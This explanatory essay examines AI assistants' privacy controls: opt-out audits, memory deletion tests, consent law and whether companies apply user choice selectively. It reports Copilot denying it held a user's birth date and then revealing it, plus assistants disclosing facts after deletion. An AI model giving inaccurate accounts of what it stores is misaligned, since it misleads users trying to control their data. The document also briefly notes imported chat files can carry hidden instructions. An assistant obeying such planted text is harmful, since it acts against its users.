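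| Users can | Products with the control | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 | 90% | 74–97% |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 | 62% | 44–77% |
| Opt out of sale or sharing of data for ads | 14 of 29 | 48% | 31–66% |
| Opt out of ad personalization | 10 of 23 | 43% | 26–63% |
| Opt out of analytics and product improvement | 7 of 29 | 24% | 12–42% |
| Opt out of human review | 6 of 30 | 20% | 10–37% |

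The totals differ because some controls don't apply to every product. The last row covers human review, in which employees or contractors may read a person's conversations. Many users would care about this if they knew of it.

A Wilson interval shows how uncertain a percentage is when it comes from a small sample. For a share *p* of *n* products, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

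(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly with so few products. For data deletion it would give an upper limit of 100.7%, whereas the upper limit from Wilson's formula can't exceed 100%.

The intervals are wide, and those for training and ad personalization overlap considerably, so the audit doesn't establish that AI products in general are more likely to offer one opt-out than the other. The intervals also depend on the sample being roughly random, but Kochar and colleagues deliberately chose big companies, and several products have the same owner and similar policies. The results therefore describe these 30 products more reliably than they describe the industry.

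The audit's main limitation is that it records which controls companies document, not whether those controls work. It counts a switch that stops half of a practice the same as one that stops it completely. The audit may also undercount controls, because the researchers worked from the United States and could have missed those available only in other countries or behind a login.

A company may document a control without saying what happens if people leave it alone, so readers may not know whether they need to refuse. Only 40% of the settings and actions had a documented default. For opt-outs that people have to request from the company, the share was 19%.

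### How companies present training opt-outs

Users also cost a company money when they refuse to let it train models on their chats. ChatGPT's setting for this, "Improve the model for everyone," is in the data controls and is on by default for personal accounts. The name is accurate but incomplete, and it makes refusing sound a little selfish. A neutral name would be "Use my chats for training."

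Anthropic didn't generally train on consumers' chats until it changed its terms in August 2025. It then asked existing users to decide, which is better than relying on a setting they might never find. But the pop-up had a large "Accept" button for the new terms and, below it, a smaller switch for training that was already on, so people who pressed "Accept" without turning off the switch agreed to both. Anthropic keeps the data of people who allow training for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who refuse. People could change the setting later, but that would not remove their data from models Anthropic had already trained.

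Exceptions can also make an opt-out less complete than it looks. Gemini users can turn off a setting called Keep Activity. But Kochar and colleagues found that if these users then send feedback about an answer, Google also receives their chats from the previous 24 hours, which it may use to improve Gemini. Engineers may need some context to understand a complaint, but probably not a whole day of chats. A checkbox for attaching the relevant conversation would let users help without undoing their earlier choice.

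Businesses have also had trouble refusing. In October 2026, Meta changed its commercial terms to let it use content from websites connected to business accounts to train and improve its products. Cole (2026) reported in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* that artists and small business owners were furious. Meta postponed the change from October 30 to November 20, removed the word "train" and limited the permission to its advertising and business products. The revised terms still gave Meta considerable freedom to use the content.

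### The legal test of symmetry

Section 7004 of the regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act comes close to the matched-pair test. Under the heading "symmetry in choice," it prohibits businesses from making the path to a more privacy-protective option longer, harder or more time-consuming than the path to a less protective one.

In one of the official examples, a design breaks the rule if opting out of the sale of personal information takes more steps than opting back in. The count for opting out starts when the person clicks the opt-out link, and the count for opting in starts when they first show interest. In another example, a cookie banner breaks the rule because its only buttons are "Accept All" and "More Information," so people can accept everything in one step but can't refuse everything in one. Anthropic's pop-up had a similar imbalance, since accepting with training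 took one tap and accepting without it took two, though whether the rule covers that choice is a separate legal question.

California's privacy agency applied the rule to Honda in March 2025. To turn off advertising cookies on the carmaker's website, people had to move a switch and then confirm the choice, but they could allow all cookies with one click. Honda agreed to pay $632,500 for this and other violations, including demanding too much personal information from people who wanted to opt out.

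The symmetry rule is less useful against Meta's policy on AI chats because it compares how easy it is to accept and to refuse, and Meta offers no way to refuse. California gives people a right to stop companies from selling their data or sharing it with others for targeted ads, but Meta uses the chats for advertising on its own apps, which probably falls outside that right. A company can therefore comply with the symmetry rule by offering no opt-out, even though offering a clumsy one could break it.

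Where the right does apply, people can avoid much of the friction by using Global Privacy Control, a signal their browser sends to every website they visit to refuse the sale or sharing of their data. California will require browsers to include such a signal from 2027. Kochar and colleagues built prototypes that pass it between AI agents, so that a travel agent's software, for example, would receive the user's refusal along with the booking request. Existing standards for communication between agents have no field for privacy preferences, so the researchers had to add the signal.

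Europe has a similar rule for people who have already agreed. Article 7(3) of the GDPR requires companies to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it, whereas California's rule compares the more protective option with the less protective one, whichever comes first. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adds that people must be able to withdraw without paying or getting worse service. OpenAI will have to satisfy Article 7(3) when it introduces its European prompt for personalized ads. If people can agree with one tap in the middle of a chat, a switch several screens deep in Settings may not be easy enough.

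Refusing in the first place can also be harder than agreeing. In January 2022, the French privacy regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because people could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. The regulator relied on France's cookie law, not Article 7(3). Google added a "Reject all" button that spring, so the missing button had not been a technical problem.

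Article 7(3) applies only when a company relies on consent. Meta relies on legitimate interest to train its AI on Europeans' public posts, so it doesn't need their agreement first, and they have only a right to object. Cole described how users in the UK and EU could reach a form through Instagram's privacy center that asked why they objected. Two who posted about it said Meta had approved their requests. The question has some legal basis, since the GDPR lets people object to this kind of use on grounds relating to their particular situation. But people who let Meta use their posts don't have to give a reason, and if Meta approves objections whatever the reason, it could drop the question. When Cole tried the form from an American account through a connection that appeared to come from London, the option to object appeared, but selecting it led to a message that the form was available only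 in certain regions.

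## Can users switch off and erase memory?

Turning off personalized ads limits how a company uses a fact about a user. Erasing the fact is harder because an assistant may store it in several places, each with its own control.

### Where assistants keep what they remember

*Saved memories* are short entries that users can normally read and delete one by one. *Recall from past chats* means the assistant looks up old conversations, or notes derived from them, when they seem relevant. *Internal records* are anything else the system uses that users can't open. Replika tells users that some memories appear in a Memory tab while others belong to "a deeper system" based on patterns in their whole conversation history. It also advises them to delete memories only when necessary.

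If someone tells ChatGPT that they have epilepsy, it may save a memory of this, and the conversation also stays in the user's history. Deleting one doesn't necessarily delete the other. OpenAI tells users to delete both, along with any mention in the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. An option called "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to raise the subject but doesn't delete the stored information. Turning memory off doesn't delete the chats either, so ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

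According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude users can switch memory off by pausing it, which keeps existing memories for later, or by resetting it, which deletes them all. Searching past chats, a feature for paying users, has a separate switch. Gemini is simpler in one respect, because under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, deleting a chat also stops Gemini from using it to personalize answers. But if a human reviewer has already read the chat, Google keeps a copy, detached from the account, for up to three years.

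| Assistant | What remains after switching memory off | What users must do to erase the rest |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories and past chats | Delete both, along with files or app connections containing the same facts |
| Claude | Past chats, and all memories if the user chose "pause" | Reset memory and delete the chats |
| Gemini | Past chats and saved instructions | Delete both, and check the memory summary |
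| Copilot | Saved memories and past chats | Press "Delete all memories," then clear the chat history in a separate privacy dashboard |
| Replika | Its help article on memory describes no off switch | Remove entries in the Memory tab; the article gives no way to clear the deeper system |

All five assistants have memory on by default, according to *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), though Google says that under European law it relies on users' consent for this feature. In February 2026, Google began rolling out recall of past chats to free Gemini users (9to5Google, *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users*, 2026).

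In 2026, two companies stopped erasing some memories automatically. Claude's older memory system removed deleted conversations from its summary within 24 hours, but by August Anthropic had moved consumers to a new system that keeps memories after the user deletes the chat they came from. Microsoft said that switching off memory in earlier versions of Copilot, its assistant, erased what the assistant had learned from conversations. The app released on August 18 keeps saved memories until the user deletes them separately.

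Both changes have a plausible innocent reason. People delete chats to tidy their chat list, and people who switch memory off for a week may want it back. But a company could serve them equally well by asking, when they delete a chat, whether to also delete the memories made from it.

Anthropic is more cautious than Google about what goes into memory. By default, Claude doesn't save topics such as health, religion or politics, and the first time it skips one, it shows a notice with an option to change the setting. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats whenever memory is on.

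### Who creates memories, and who turns them off

ChatGPT usually saves memories without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. Their histories contained 2,050 memory entries. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember," "save" and "forget," and found a request in only 84 cases. ChatGPT had created or changed the other 96% without a request.

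That figure is probably a little high, because a keyword search misses requests like "from now on, call me Sam." Dash and colleagues also list only English trigger words, while 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But even if the search missed four out of five requests, ChatGPT would still have initiated about 80% of the entries.

Most memory entries accurately reflected what people had told ChatGPT. Some were intimate, including one that recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions. About 7% contained data that European law treats as especially sensitive, most often about health, although OpenAI's policy was not to save such details unless the user asked. The 7% is a rough estimate because GPT-4o labeled the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time.

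Few people seem to switch memory off. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, January 2026) reports on ten computer science students who completed office tasks on an imitation of ChatGPT. The documents contained sensitive information such as bank details and Social Security numbers, but the researchers didn't tell the students that the study was about privacy. In the first session, nobody opened the memory or training settings. In the second, a panel with shortcuts to both settings appeared when a student tried to send sensitive information. Five students used at least one of them, but only two turned memory off.

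People may value memory. Seven of the ten gave reasons for keeping it, such as not having to repeat a prompt or getting better answers. If most users feel this way, having memory on by default suits them, and a company would gain little by making the switch hard to find.

The other reading is that people don't understand the control. Both students who turned memory off were unsure what it did. One wondered whether the chatbot would also forget earlier messages in the same conversation, and the other hadn't expected it to. The imitation chatbot did forget them, because its "memory" was only the last seven messages. On the real ChatGPT, the switch controls what carries over between conversations, so users lose much less by turning it off. The students' reasons for keeping memory are therefore weak evidence of whether people want a lasting profile.

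Ten students are too few to show how common either reading is. But use of the two controls rose from none to five out of ten once the students could see them, so people may want a setting they haven't looked for. A company that cites low use of an off switch as proof that people like memory should first show that those people know what the switch does.

### Testing whether deletion works

Even users who find every control have to trust that it works. Jarin and colleagues tested free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026 and published the results in November. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, including birth dates, illnesses, debts and job promotions. In scripted chats, these people revealed the facts while asking for ordinary help, such as drafting an email or planning a budget, but never asked the assistant to remember anything.

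Jarin and colleagues chose rare but believable facts so that they could tell memory from guessing. If one person in five would name pizza as their favorite food, an assistant that had forgotten everything could still be right 20% of the time by guessing pizza. But if only one person in 10,000 has a particular combination of age, illness and family history, a correct answer almost certainly comes from memory. The researchers used an older language model to check that the facts were hard to predict.

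Some attributes, such as relationship status, have only a few possible values, so an assistant could guess them correctly by chance. The researchers don't describe testing a comparison account that had never received the facts. Such a test would have shown how often each assistant guesses correctly.

They then questioned the assistants under three settings:

1. All memory was on, and the chats were still there.
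2. The researchers had deleted the chats but kept the assistant's longer-term memory.
3. They had deleted both and waited 48 hours, because companies warn that deletions take time to spread through their systems.

Some questions were direct ("Do you remember my blood type? If yes, tell me exactly."). Others were indirect, such as a task that required the fact or an urgent half-finished sentence for the assistant to complete. The researchers repeated each round three times and had GPT-4.1 mark the answers. It agreed with human markers on 99% of a sample of 500.

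### What users could see

Before the final deletion, Jarin and colleagues compared the memories that users could open with what the assistants revealed when asked about each attribute. On average, the visible lists contained about 21% of the 83 attributes and direct questions brought out about 42%, so users could see roughly half as much as the assistants would reveal. The abstract describes this gap of 21.2 percentage points as "around 20% on average."

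The gap between what the list showed and what questions revealed varied widely by product. ChatGPT's list showed 40% of the attributes, while questions revealed 71%. Gemini and Copilot listed none, but questions revealed 30% and 35%, respectively. Replika's gap was about 10 percentage points. For Claude, the list and the questions each revealed 25%, but not exactly the same attributes, since all the checks together found 31%.

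Users also can't reliably check what an assistant remembers by asking it. Microsoft had advised Copilot users to confirm changes to its memory by asking, "What do you know about me?" In one of the audit's examples, Copilot denied having a user's birth date, then supplied it when asked indirectly. A user who believed the denial would have had no reason to delete the date.

### What came back after deletion

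All five products still revealed some information after the researchers deleted the chats and memories. This table shows the percentage of answers that disclosed the correct fact.

| Product | Direct questions, chats deleted but memory kept | Direct questions, both deleted | Indirect questions, both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 6.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 13.7% |
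| Replika | About 26% | 13.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 2.9% |

Replika's first figure follows from the average for all five products. After deletion, ChatGPT revealed details such as a user's ulcerative colitis, estrangement from their parents and approval for an H-1B work visa. Replika often revealed mental health problems, and Copilot revealed names, family details and a job promotion.

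The difference between the first two columns is more informative than the fact that no product scored zero throughout. Deleting memory removed nearly everything from Claude and Gemini, about half from Replika and a quarter from ChatGPT, but almost nothing from Copilot. These results apply to the products as they were in early summer, before Microsoft replaced the Copilot app and while Anthropic's memory system was still changing.

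### Policy, engineering or measurement error

Claude's 0.6% in the table could be measurement error, since GPT-4.1 disagreed with the human markers about 1% of the time. But in a second batch of accounts, which had received the facts in pasted text, Claude disclosed 5.0% after deletion, which is too much for marking errors alone to explain.

Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain ChatGPT's and Copilot's correct answers. Gemini got the same direct questions about the same people and answered none correctly, so an assistant with no memory of a user doesn't automatically score 25%. ChatGPT may guess more often than Gemini, but it would be very unlikely to guess ulcerative colitis by chance.

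The procedure leaves more room for doubt. OpenAI allows up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT has learned from past chats after a user turns that feature off, so some facts may still have been awaiting deletion when the researchers checked two days later. Repeating the questions after a month would show whether those facts disappeared. The researchers also report clearing ChatGPT's chats and saved memories but don't mention the separate memory summary. For Gemini, the option to delete all memories wasn't available, and they don't describe how they cleared Replika's memory. If a fact survived because the researchers missed a control, the company didn't break a promise, though an ordinary user would probably miss that control too.

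There is little evidence that companies have a policy of keeping facts users have tried to erase, and their published rules suggest the opposite. Microsoft told users that Copilot "does not remember demographic or other sensitive data," though the audit contradicts this. A company that secretly kept such data on purpose would also have good reason to stop its chatbot from revealing it to anyone who asked. Anthropic and OpenAI do, however, have a policy of keeping memories after the user deletes a chat, and both say so openly.

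Engineering difficulty seems to be the best explanation for the larger failures. Once a system has copied a fact into summaries, search indexes and other records, erasing it means deleting every copy. After the ordinary chats, Copilot's visible memory list contained none of the facts, so "delete all" had nothing on the list to remove. In the batch with pasted text, the list contained many of the facts, and deletion cut disclosures from 33.3% to 1.9%. Apparently, the button worked on facts in the list, but Copilot stored facts from ordinary chats somewhere else.

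Deletion is difficult, which explains such a failure but doesn't fully excuse it. Claude and Gemini deleted nearly everything, although they had less to delete. The audit found that they had stored about a third of the attributes, compared with 81% for ChatGPT. A company that chooses to save more about its users makes deletion harder for itself, and it can postpone a memory feature until the delete button works.

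Jarin and colleagues want regulators to require what they call functional deletion, which means an erased fact can no longer be retrieved or affect the assistant's later answers and actions. An assistant would fail that standard if it brought up a diagnosis the user had erased, whether from a saved memory, an old chat or an internal record.

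## What does uneven treatment show about motive?

Copilot's failure to delete what users had told it was probably an engineering fault, though it left Microsoft with usable data. Companies can benefit from unplanned faults, so anyone inferring motive from uneven treatment has to allow for such cases.

### The consistency argument

The case against a company runs as follows:

1. The company defends a profitable choice by saying that users should decide for themselves.
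2. That reason covers the matching unprofitable choice just as well.
3. The company honors the profitable choice but not the unprofitable one.
4. No relevant difference between the two choices accounts for this.
5. Something other than the principle therefore determines where the company applies it.

Uneven treatment alone doesn't show why a company neglects some user choices. Profit is the best explanation if the neglected choices are mostly the ones that cost the company money. A company that neglected profitable choices just as often would look careless or busy. OpenAI neglects one such profitable choice by offering no tool for importing chats.

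The English philosopher R. M. Hare gave a well-known account of why a principle has to cover both cases. As LeMasters explains in *Hare on Universalizability*, Hare argued in his 1963 book *Freedom and Reason* that people who judge an act to be right do so because of some feature of it, which commits them to the same judgment about any act that is like it in the relevant respects. An introductory essay, *Richard Hare*, gives the example of a promise. If I say that it is wrong for me to break a promise to you but fine for you to break the same promise to me, and only our roles differ, my reasoning is mistaken.

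In Hare's own example, Ann owes money to Ben, Ben owes money to Carla, and the law lets creditors have their debtors jailed. Ben wants to say that he ought to have Ann jailed because she won't pay. But then he has to accept that Carla ought to have him jailed, and if he can't accept that, he must give up his claim about Ann. The argument holds even if Carla would never do it or doesn't exist, because Ben only has to imagine being the debtor.

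Like Ben, an AI company has customers and is itself a customer. Suppose its payroll provider trained models on its employees' records, offered no way to refuse, and explained that this kept the price down. If the AI company would object, it can't consistently give its own users the same explanation.

Ben can respond in several ways. He can admit that he isn't making a moral claim, as a company does when it says a policy is simply a business decision. He can accept that he should go to jail too, which Hare thought only a "fanatic" would do. More often, he will say that his debt is different from Ann's. The philosopher Don Locke thought this made Hare's requirement trivial, since it then seems to mean only that cases are alike unless they are different. No two choices are identical, so a company can always find some difference between subscribing and canceling.

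Hare answered that Ben may cite a difference in his situation only if he would still treat it as relevant when somebody else had it. A company could pass this test by accepting "it would cost us money" as an excuse from everyone, including its suppliers. But then it would be claiming only that users should decide when the seller can afford it, which is much weaker than what Altman or Zuckerberg claimed. Even with this test, we need evidence to know whether a security risk or an engineering cost is real in a particular case.

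Alasdair MacIntyre objected that some moral judgments don't apply to everyone. A pacifist, for example, may believe that he ought not to fight, yet not condemn people who do. This objection does little to defend the companies, because the pacifist asks more of himself than of others, whereas a company that trusts users only when doing so is profitable is excusing itself.

A better defense comes from an objection to another of Hare's views, that sincerely agreeing you ought to do something means intending to do it if you can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* notes the obvious objection that people often fail to do what they think they should. Managers who believe in easy data exports may keep postponing them in favor of features with a launch date. These managers hold the principle but fail to live up to it.

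Scott Alexander described a related fault in how people argue in Slate Star Codex's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014). He imagined the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Heraclitus tells the ranchers that the cows can't be theirs because nothing keeps its identity over time, but when he deposits the proceeds, he expects the bank to recognize him as the same man next week. Alexander's test is whether people would apply their standard to everything else, or only where it benefits them.

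An AI company would fail this test if it demanded long-term studies before limiting a companion feature but withheld an export tool because of an unmeasured risk of leaks. Critics can also fail it if they cite users' right to decide to argue for an advertising opt-out but ignore that right when the subject is erotica. Alexander doesn't require anyone to follow a principle to the point of absurdity. A company may treat user choice as one consideration among several, as long as it also does so when the choice makes money.

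### What inconsistency leaves open

Hare insisted that offenses against universalizability are logical, not moral. Someone who commits one has to give up one of two judgments, but logic doesn't determine which. A company that champions AI partners and makes them hard to leave could become consistent by making them easy to leave, or by no longer talking about choice and restricting both entering and leaving these relationships. Consistency doesn't require the first remedy, though users would presumably prefer it.

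A company's selective use of a principle doesn't make the principle false. Adults may well be the best judges of whether an AI friend improves their lives, even if the executive who says so wouldn't let them opt out of having their chats with it used for advertising.

Inconsistency also doesn't show that the defended feature is harmful. A company can defend a harmless product cynically or a dangerous one in good faith, so we have to judge whether AI companions harm people by their effects on users. But inconsistency does affect how far we should trust a company on matters we can't check. If a company has cited users' judgment only when doing so was profitable, and it now says its unpublished research shows users are happy, we have reason to ask for the data.

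### Pretext and self-deception

A company's appeal to user choice is a *pretext* if the company would have made the same decision without that reason and doesn't intend to honor user choice elsewhere. People can also apply a principle selectively without noticing. *The motivated use of moral principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) asked 88 students whether it was right to throw a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. Half read about sacrificing "Tyrone Payton" to save members of the New York Philharmonic, and half about sacrificing "Chip Ellsworth III" to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The names were meant to suggest a Black man and a white man.

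Liberal students were more willing to endorse sacrificing one person to save many when that person was named Chip. Students who were more conservative showed no reliable difference. In a later experiment about war, conservatives accepted unintended civilian deaths more readily when the victims were Iraqi than when they were American, while liberals showed no reliable difference.

People seemed unaware that they were doing this. In a version set on a lifeboat, 92% of the participants asked said they would not have answered differently had the victim been of another race. When 38 students judged both trolley cases, their two answers were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.98. They stuck to their first answer, so liberals who read about Tyrone first also tended to reject sacrificing Chip.

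The samples were small, and several results barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the size of the bias is uncertain. Students judging imaginary emergencies also differ from a company with lawyers and product reviews. Still, the students' consistency when they saw both cases suggests how a company could unintentionally adopt a double standard. If one team designs the companion and another designs the cancellation page, nobody may compare the two. Vohs (2013) makes the related point that rationalizing can let people behave unethically and still think of themselves as moral.

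Once a regulator, a journalist or an employee has shown a company's executives both cases, they can no longer say that they never noticed the difference. They may have a good reason for keeping it, but we can then ask them what it is.

### Putting numbers on the inference

How much should an asymmetry change our minds? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds of a pretext afterward = odds beforehand × (probability of the asymmetry if the appeal is a pretext ÷ probability of the asymmetry if it is sincere)

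Suppose the odds are even that a company is using a pretext. Suppose also that a company using a pretext would treat the pair unevenly 90% of the time, and a sincere one 40% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the second shouldn't be near zero, because security checks, unfinished tools and bugs can lead sincere companies to treat the pair unevenly too. Seeing uneven treatment would then raise the odds of a pretext to 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 69%. That would justify asking the company for an explanation, but not accusing its executives of lying.

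Suppose we can rule out the main innocent explanation, and the chance that a sincere company would behave this way falls from 0.4 to 0.15. The odds that the company is using a pretext then rise to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. This assumes that the chance of a company using a pretext behaving this way remains 0.9, which is reasonable if such a company would have made leaving hard anyway.

| What we observe | Probability if a pretext | Probability if sincere | Resulting chance of a pretext |
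|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven treatment, with innocent explanations open | 0.9 | 0.4 | 69% |
| Uneven treatment, with the main innocent explanation ruled out | 0.9 | 0.15 | 86% |
| Even treatment that the law requires | 0.8 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Even treatment that the company chose freely | 0.1 | 0.6 | 14% |

When the law requires a company to treat user choices evenly, doing so is weak evidence of its motive. If a sincere company would comply 90% of the time and a company using a pretext would comply 80% of the time, compliance raises the chance that the company is sincere from 50% to only 53%. Amazon's new cancellation process is similarly weak evidence because Amazon agreed to it in a settlement.

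Voluntary even treatment is much more informative. Using the first row's numbers, a company using a pretext treats the pair evenly only 10% of the time and a sincere company 60% of the time, so seeing even treatment raises the chance of sincerity to 86%. A sincere company can therefore give good evidence of its sincerity by honoring a costly choice before anyone makes it do so.

The conclusion also depends on the starting odds, so two reasonable people can look at the same cancel button and disagree about the company. Someone who starts out thinking that one appeal in five is a pretext would raise that estimate to 36% after seeing the asymmetry, and to 60% after ruling out the innocent explanation.

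It is also easy to count the same evidence several times. If a company's export, deletion and cancellation tools are all poor because one understaffed team looks after them, the second and third add little to the evidence from the first. Treating them as three independent asymmetries would multiply the odds by 2.25 three times, raising even odds to about 11 to 1, or 92%.

Self-deception complicates the calculation because it would produce the same asymmetry as a pretext. Suppose a pretext, self-deception and an evenly applied principle are equally likely at first, and the asymmetry is 90% likely under either of the first two and 40% likely under the third. After seeing the asymmetry, we should put a pretext and self-deception at 41% each and an evenly applied principle at 18%. The chance that profit influences where the company applies its principle has risen from 67% to 82%, but the chance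 that the company is knowingly misleading people is still below half. Users who can't find how to leave may not care whether the company is misleading them knowingly, but anyone accusing it of lying needs evidence of what its executives knew.

### Testing the innocent explanations

Companies usually have five innocent explanations for uneven treatment, and each leads to different predictions than the profit explanation does. Two of them, cost and low demand, are also business reasons, but they count as innocent because they would discourage a company from offering a profitable option as much as an unprofitable one.

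| Explanation | What to compare | Result that favors the explanation | Result that favors profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The same company in different regions | The control is missing everywhere | The control exists only where the law requires it |
| Security | Export against import and other actions that expose data | Similar risks bring similar checks | Only leaving brings strict checks |
| Other people's data | Business plans against consumer plans | Both face limits on export | Only consumers face them |
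| Protecting vulnerable users | Limits on leaving against limits on buying and staying | The company slows all of them | The company slows only leaving |
| Low demand | The same choice before and after its effect on revenue changes | Treatment stays the same | Treatment gets worse when the choice starts to cost money |

A company that already offers a control in one region has paid for most of the engineering, as *The Wall Street Journal* had with online cancellation. Translation, customer support and legal review still cost money, so a delay of a few months in offering the control elsewhere is weak evidence of motive, but a delay of several years is harder to excuse.

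We have to check exactly what the company built, though. Meta's regional exemptions show that it can run its apps in a whole country without using chats for ads, but they don't show that it has built a way to exempt individual users. Regional gaps can also hurt the company. Google withheld its import tools from Europe at launch, even though those tools win it customers.

Exports and imports carry different security risks. A thief could use an export to steal years of private conversations, while an imported file could contain hidden instructions that the new assistant might follow. A company could reasonably check them differently, so a difference in the number of steps isn't enough to show motive.

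The comparison is more useful if it includes a profitable action that exposes the same information as an export. Signing in on a new phone lets whoever is holding it read every saved chat, and linking an email account to an assistant may expose even more. If a company accepts a texted code for those actions but requires an identity document and a week's wait for an export, preventing theft is probably not its main motive. A thief can copy a whole file faster than they can scroll through the chats, which would justify one more check before the download but hardly a week's wait.

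A law firm's or clinic's account is likely to contain far more sensitive information about other people than a typical consumer's. If a company lets the administrator of a business account export everything but refuses consumers out of concern for the people they mention, it is applying that concern selectively. The company could fairly reply that a business often takes on legal responsibility for its clients' data by contract, while an individual doesn't. We could then check whether the company shows the same concern when it uses the data itself. If it won't let someone export a chat about their sister but uses that chat to choose ads, protecting the sister isn't its main reason for refusing.

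The company behind a companion app might make people wait a day before deleting an account, because someone in distress could destroy something they would later miss. But a person in that state could also buy an annual plan at three in the morning or talk to the chatbot for six hours. A company worried about rash decisions would slow those down too. OpenAI deserves some credit for holding back adult mode partly to protect minors, though that decision may not have cost it much.

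Companies can say that few people want an option, but usage is a poor check on that claim if the option is hard to find. A better test is a choice whose effect on revenue has changed while demand for it probably hasn't. For example, once ChatGPT's free plan carried ads, a longer conversation there could earn OpenAI money instead of only costing it money, while nothing changed on the ad-free Plus plan.

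Suppose, to invent an example, that an assistant suggests a break in 40% of very long conversations on both its free and its paid plan. After ads arrive on the free plan, the figure falls to 15% there and to 35% on the paid plan. The effect associated with ads is the difference between the two changes:

(15 − 40) − (35 − 40) = −20 percentage points

A new model or a general redesign could explain the five-point fall that both plans share, but not the free plan's additional 20-point fall, unless the company changed something else on that plan at the same time. Low demand couldn't explain the additional fall either, unless free users had suddenly stopped wanting breaks. This comparison is the most useful of the five because the company, the product and the choice all stay the same. It is also the hardest to make because someone has to record how the assistant behaves before the ads arrive.

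### What the tobacco companies' files revealed

Cigarette companies also defended their product by appealing to choice, and lawsuits later forced them to hand over internal documents. We can therefore compare what they said in public with what they wrote in private, whereas for AI companies we mostly have only public statements and products. The two choices to compare are smoking, which made the cigarette companies money, and quitting, which cost them money.

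The tobacco industry's favorite phrase was "freedom of choice." *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation* (Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) found that in public relations the phrase meant liberty and the right to smoke, while in court it meant that smokers had only themselves to blame for their injuries.

This defense depended on smokers being able to stop. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) quotes a memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade group, warning that companies "can't defend smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted.'" The paper reports that the industry had believed since the 1960s that nicotine was addictive and denied it in public until the early 2000s. The memo shows that people in the industry understood that addiction undermined their appeal to choice,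 which no comparison of products could have revealed.

The companies also interfered with quitting. Dow Chemical's drug subsidiary sold Nicorette, a nicotine gum for quitting smoking, and sent doctors a newsletter about helping their patients quit. Philip Morris, which had bought about $8 million of chemicals from Dow in 1982, complained that the marketing was anti-cigarette. UCSF's *Tobacco firms used financial ties to weaken market for anti-smoking products* (2002) reports that the newsletter ended after one issue and that by 1984 Dow's educational material was a single sentence telling people who wanted to quit to see their doctor. According to Philip Morris's documents, future purchases would depend partly on "the course of the Nicorette program."

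Documents like these can change the odds of pretext far more than uneven treatment can. If a company using a pretext were 20 times as likely to produce such a memo as a sincere one, finding the memo would raise the odds of pretext from 2.25:1 to 45:1, a probability of about 98%.

The researchers who studied these files were open critics of the industry, and several worked at the University of California, San Francisco. But a federal court reached a similar conclusion after the companies' lawyers had contested the evidence. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had manipulated nicotine to sustain addiction and misled people about low-tar cigarettes to discourage them from quitting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She also ordered them to keep publishing their internal litigation documents for 15 years, according to Tobacco Control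 Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006).

Kessler found that the government hadn't proved its accusation that the companies held back safer cigarettes on purpose. The files also contain some evidence in the industry's favor. In the 1990s, Philip Morris's scientists argued internally that nicotine was only one of several reasons people smoke. The company was saying something similar in public, and most addiction researchers now agree that other causes matter at least as much as nicotine.

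Philip Morris later appeared to honor both choices. In September 2004 it launched QuitAssist, a website that directed smokers to help with quitting. McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017) traced the site's origins in *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*. Lawsuits and the threat of regulation had pushed Philip Morris to look more responsible, and most smokers in its focus groups assumed that someone was forcing it to help. Its consultants tested six explanations of why it would want to help smokers quit, but the team in charge chose none of them.

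The planning documents for Philip Morris's QuitAssist program suggest that the team was sincere. It studied methods of quitting in detail and considered telephone counseling and a $25 coupon for quitting aids, which one consulting firm thought could do the most to raise quit rates. A program with both would have cost $65.8 million in its first year. Philip Morris instead spent $17 million on QuitAssist over 2003 and 2004, compared with $8.3 billion on marketing tobacco in 2003 alone. Independent researchers later found that smokers who watched a QuitAssist ad were more likely to smoke afterward than those who watched other public service ads.

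McDaniel and colleagues suggest that the plan may have shrunk through ordinary compromise, though they also point to the company's basic conflict of interest. Both could be true, since the people who design a way out may mean well while the people who approve the budget may give them too little to make it work. An AI company's export or deletion team could be in the same position, so its sincerity would tell us little about the company's priorities.

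The comparison with tobacco has limits. Cigarettes kill many of the people who use them, and nothing comparable is known about chatbots. Cigarette companies also had decades to accumulate incriminating memos, and it took years of litigation to make them public. Lawsuits against AI companies may end sooner, since a settlement like the one in the Garcia case can close a suit before the public sees the company's files.

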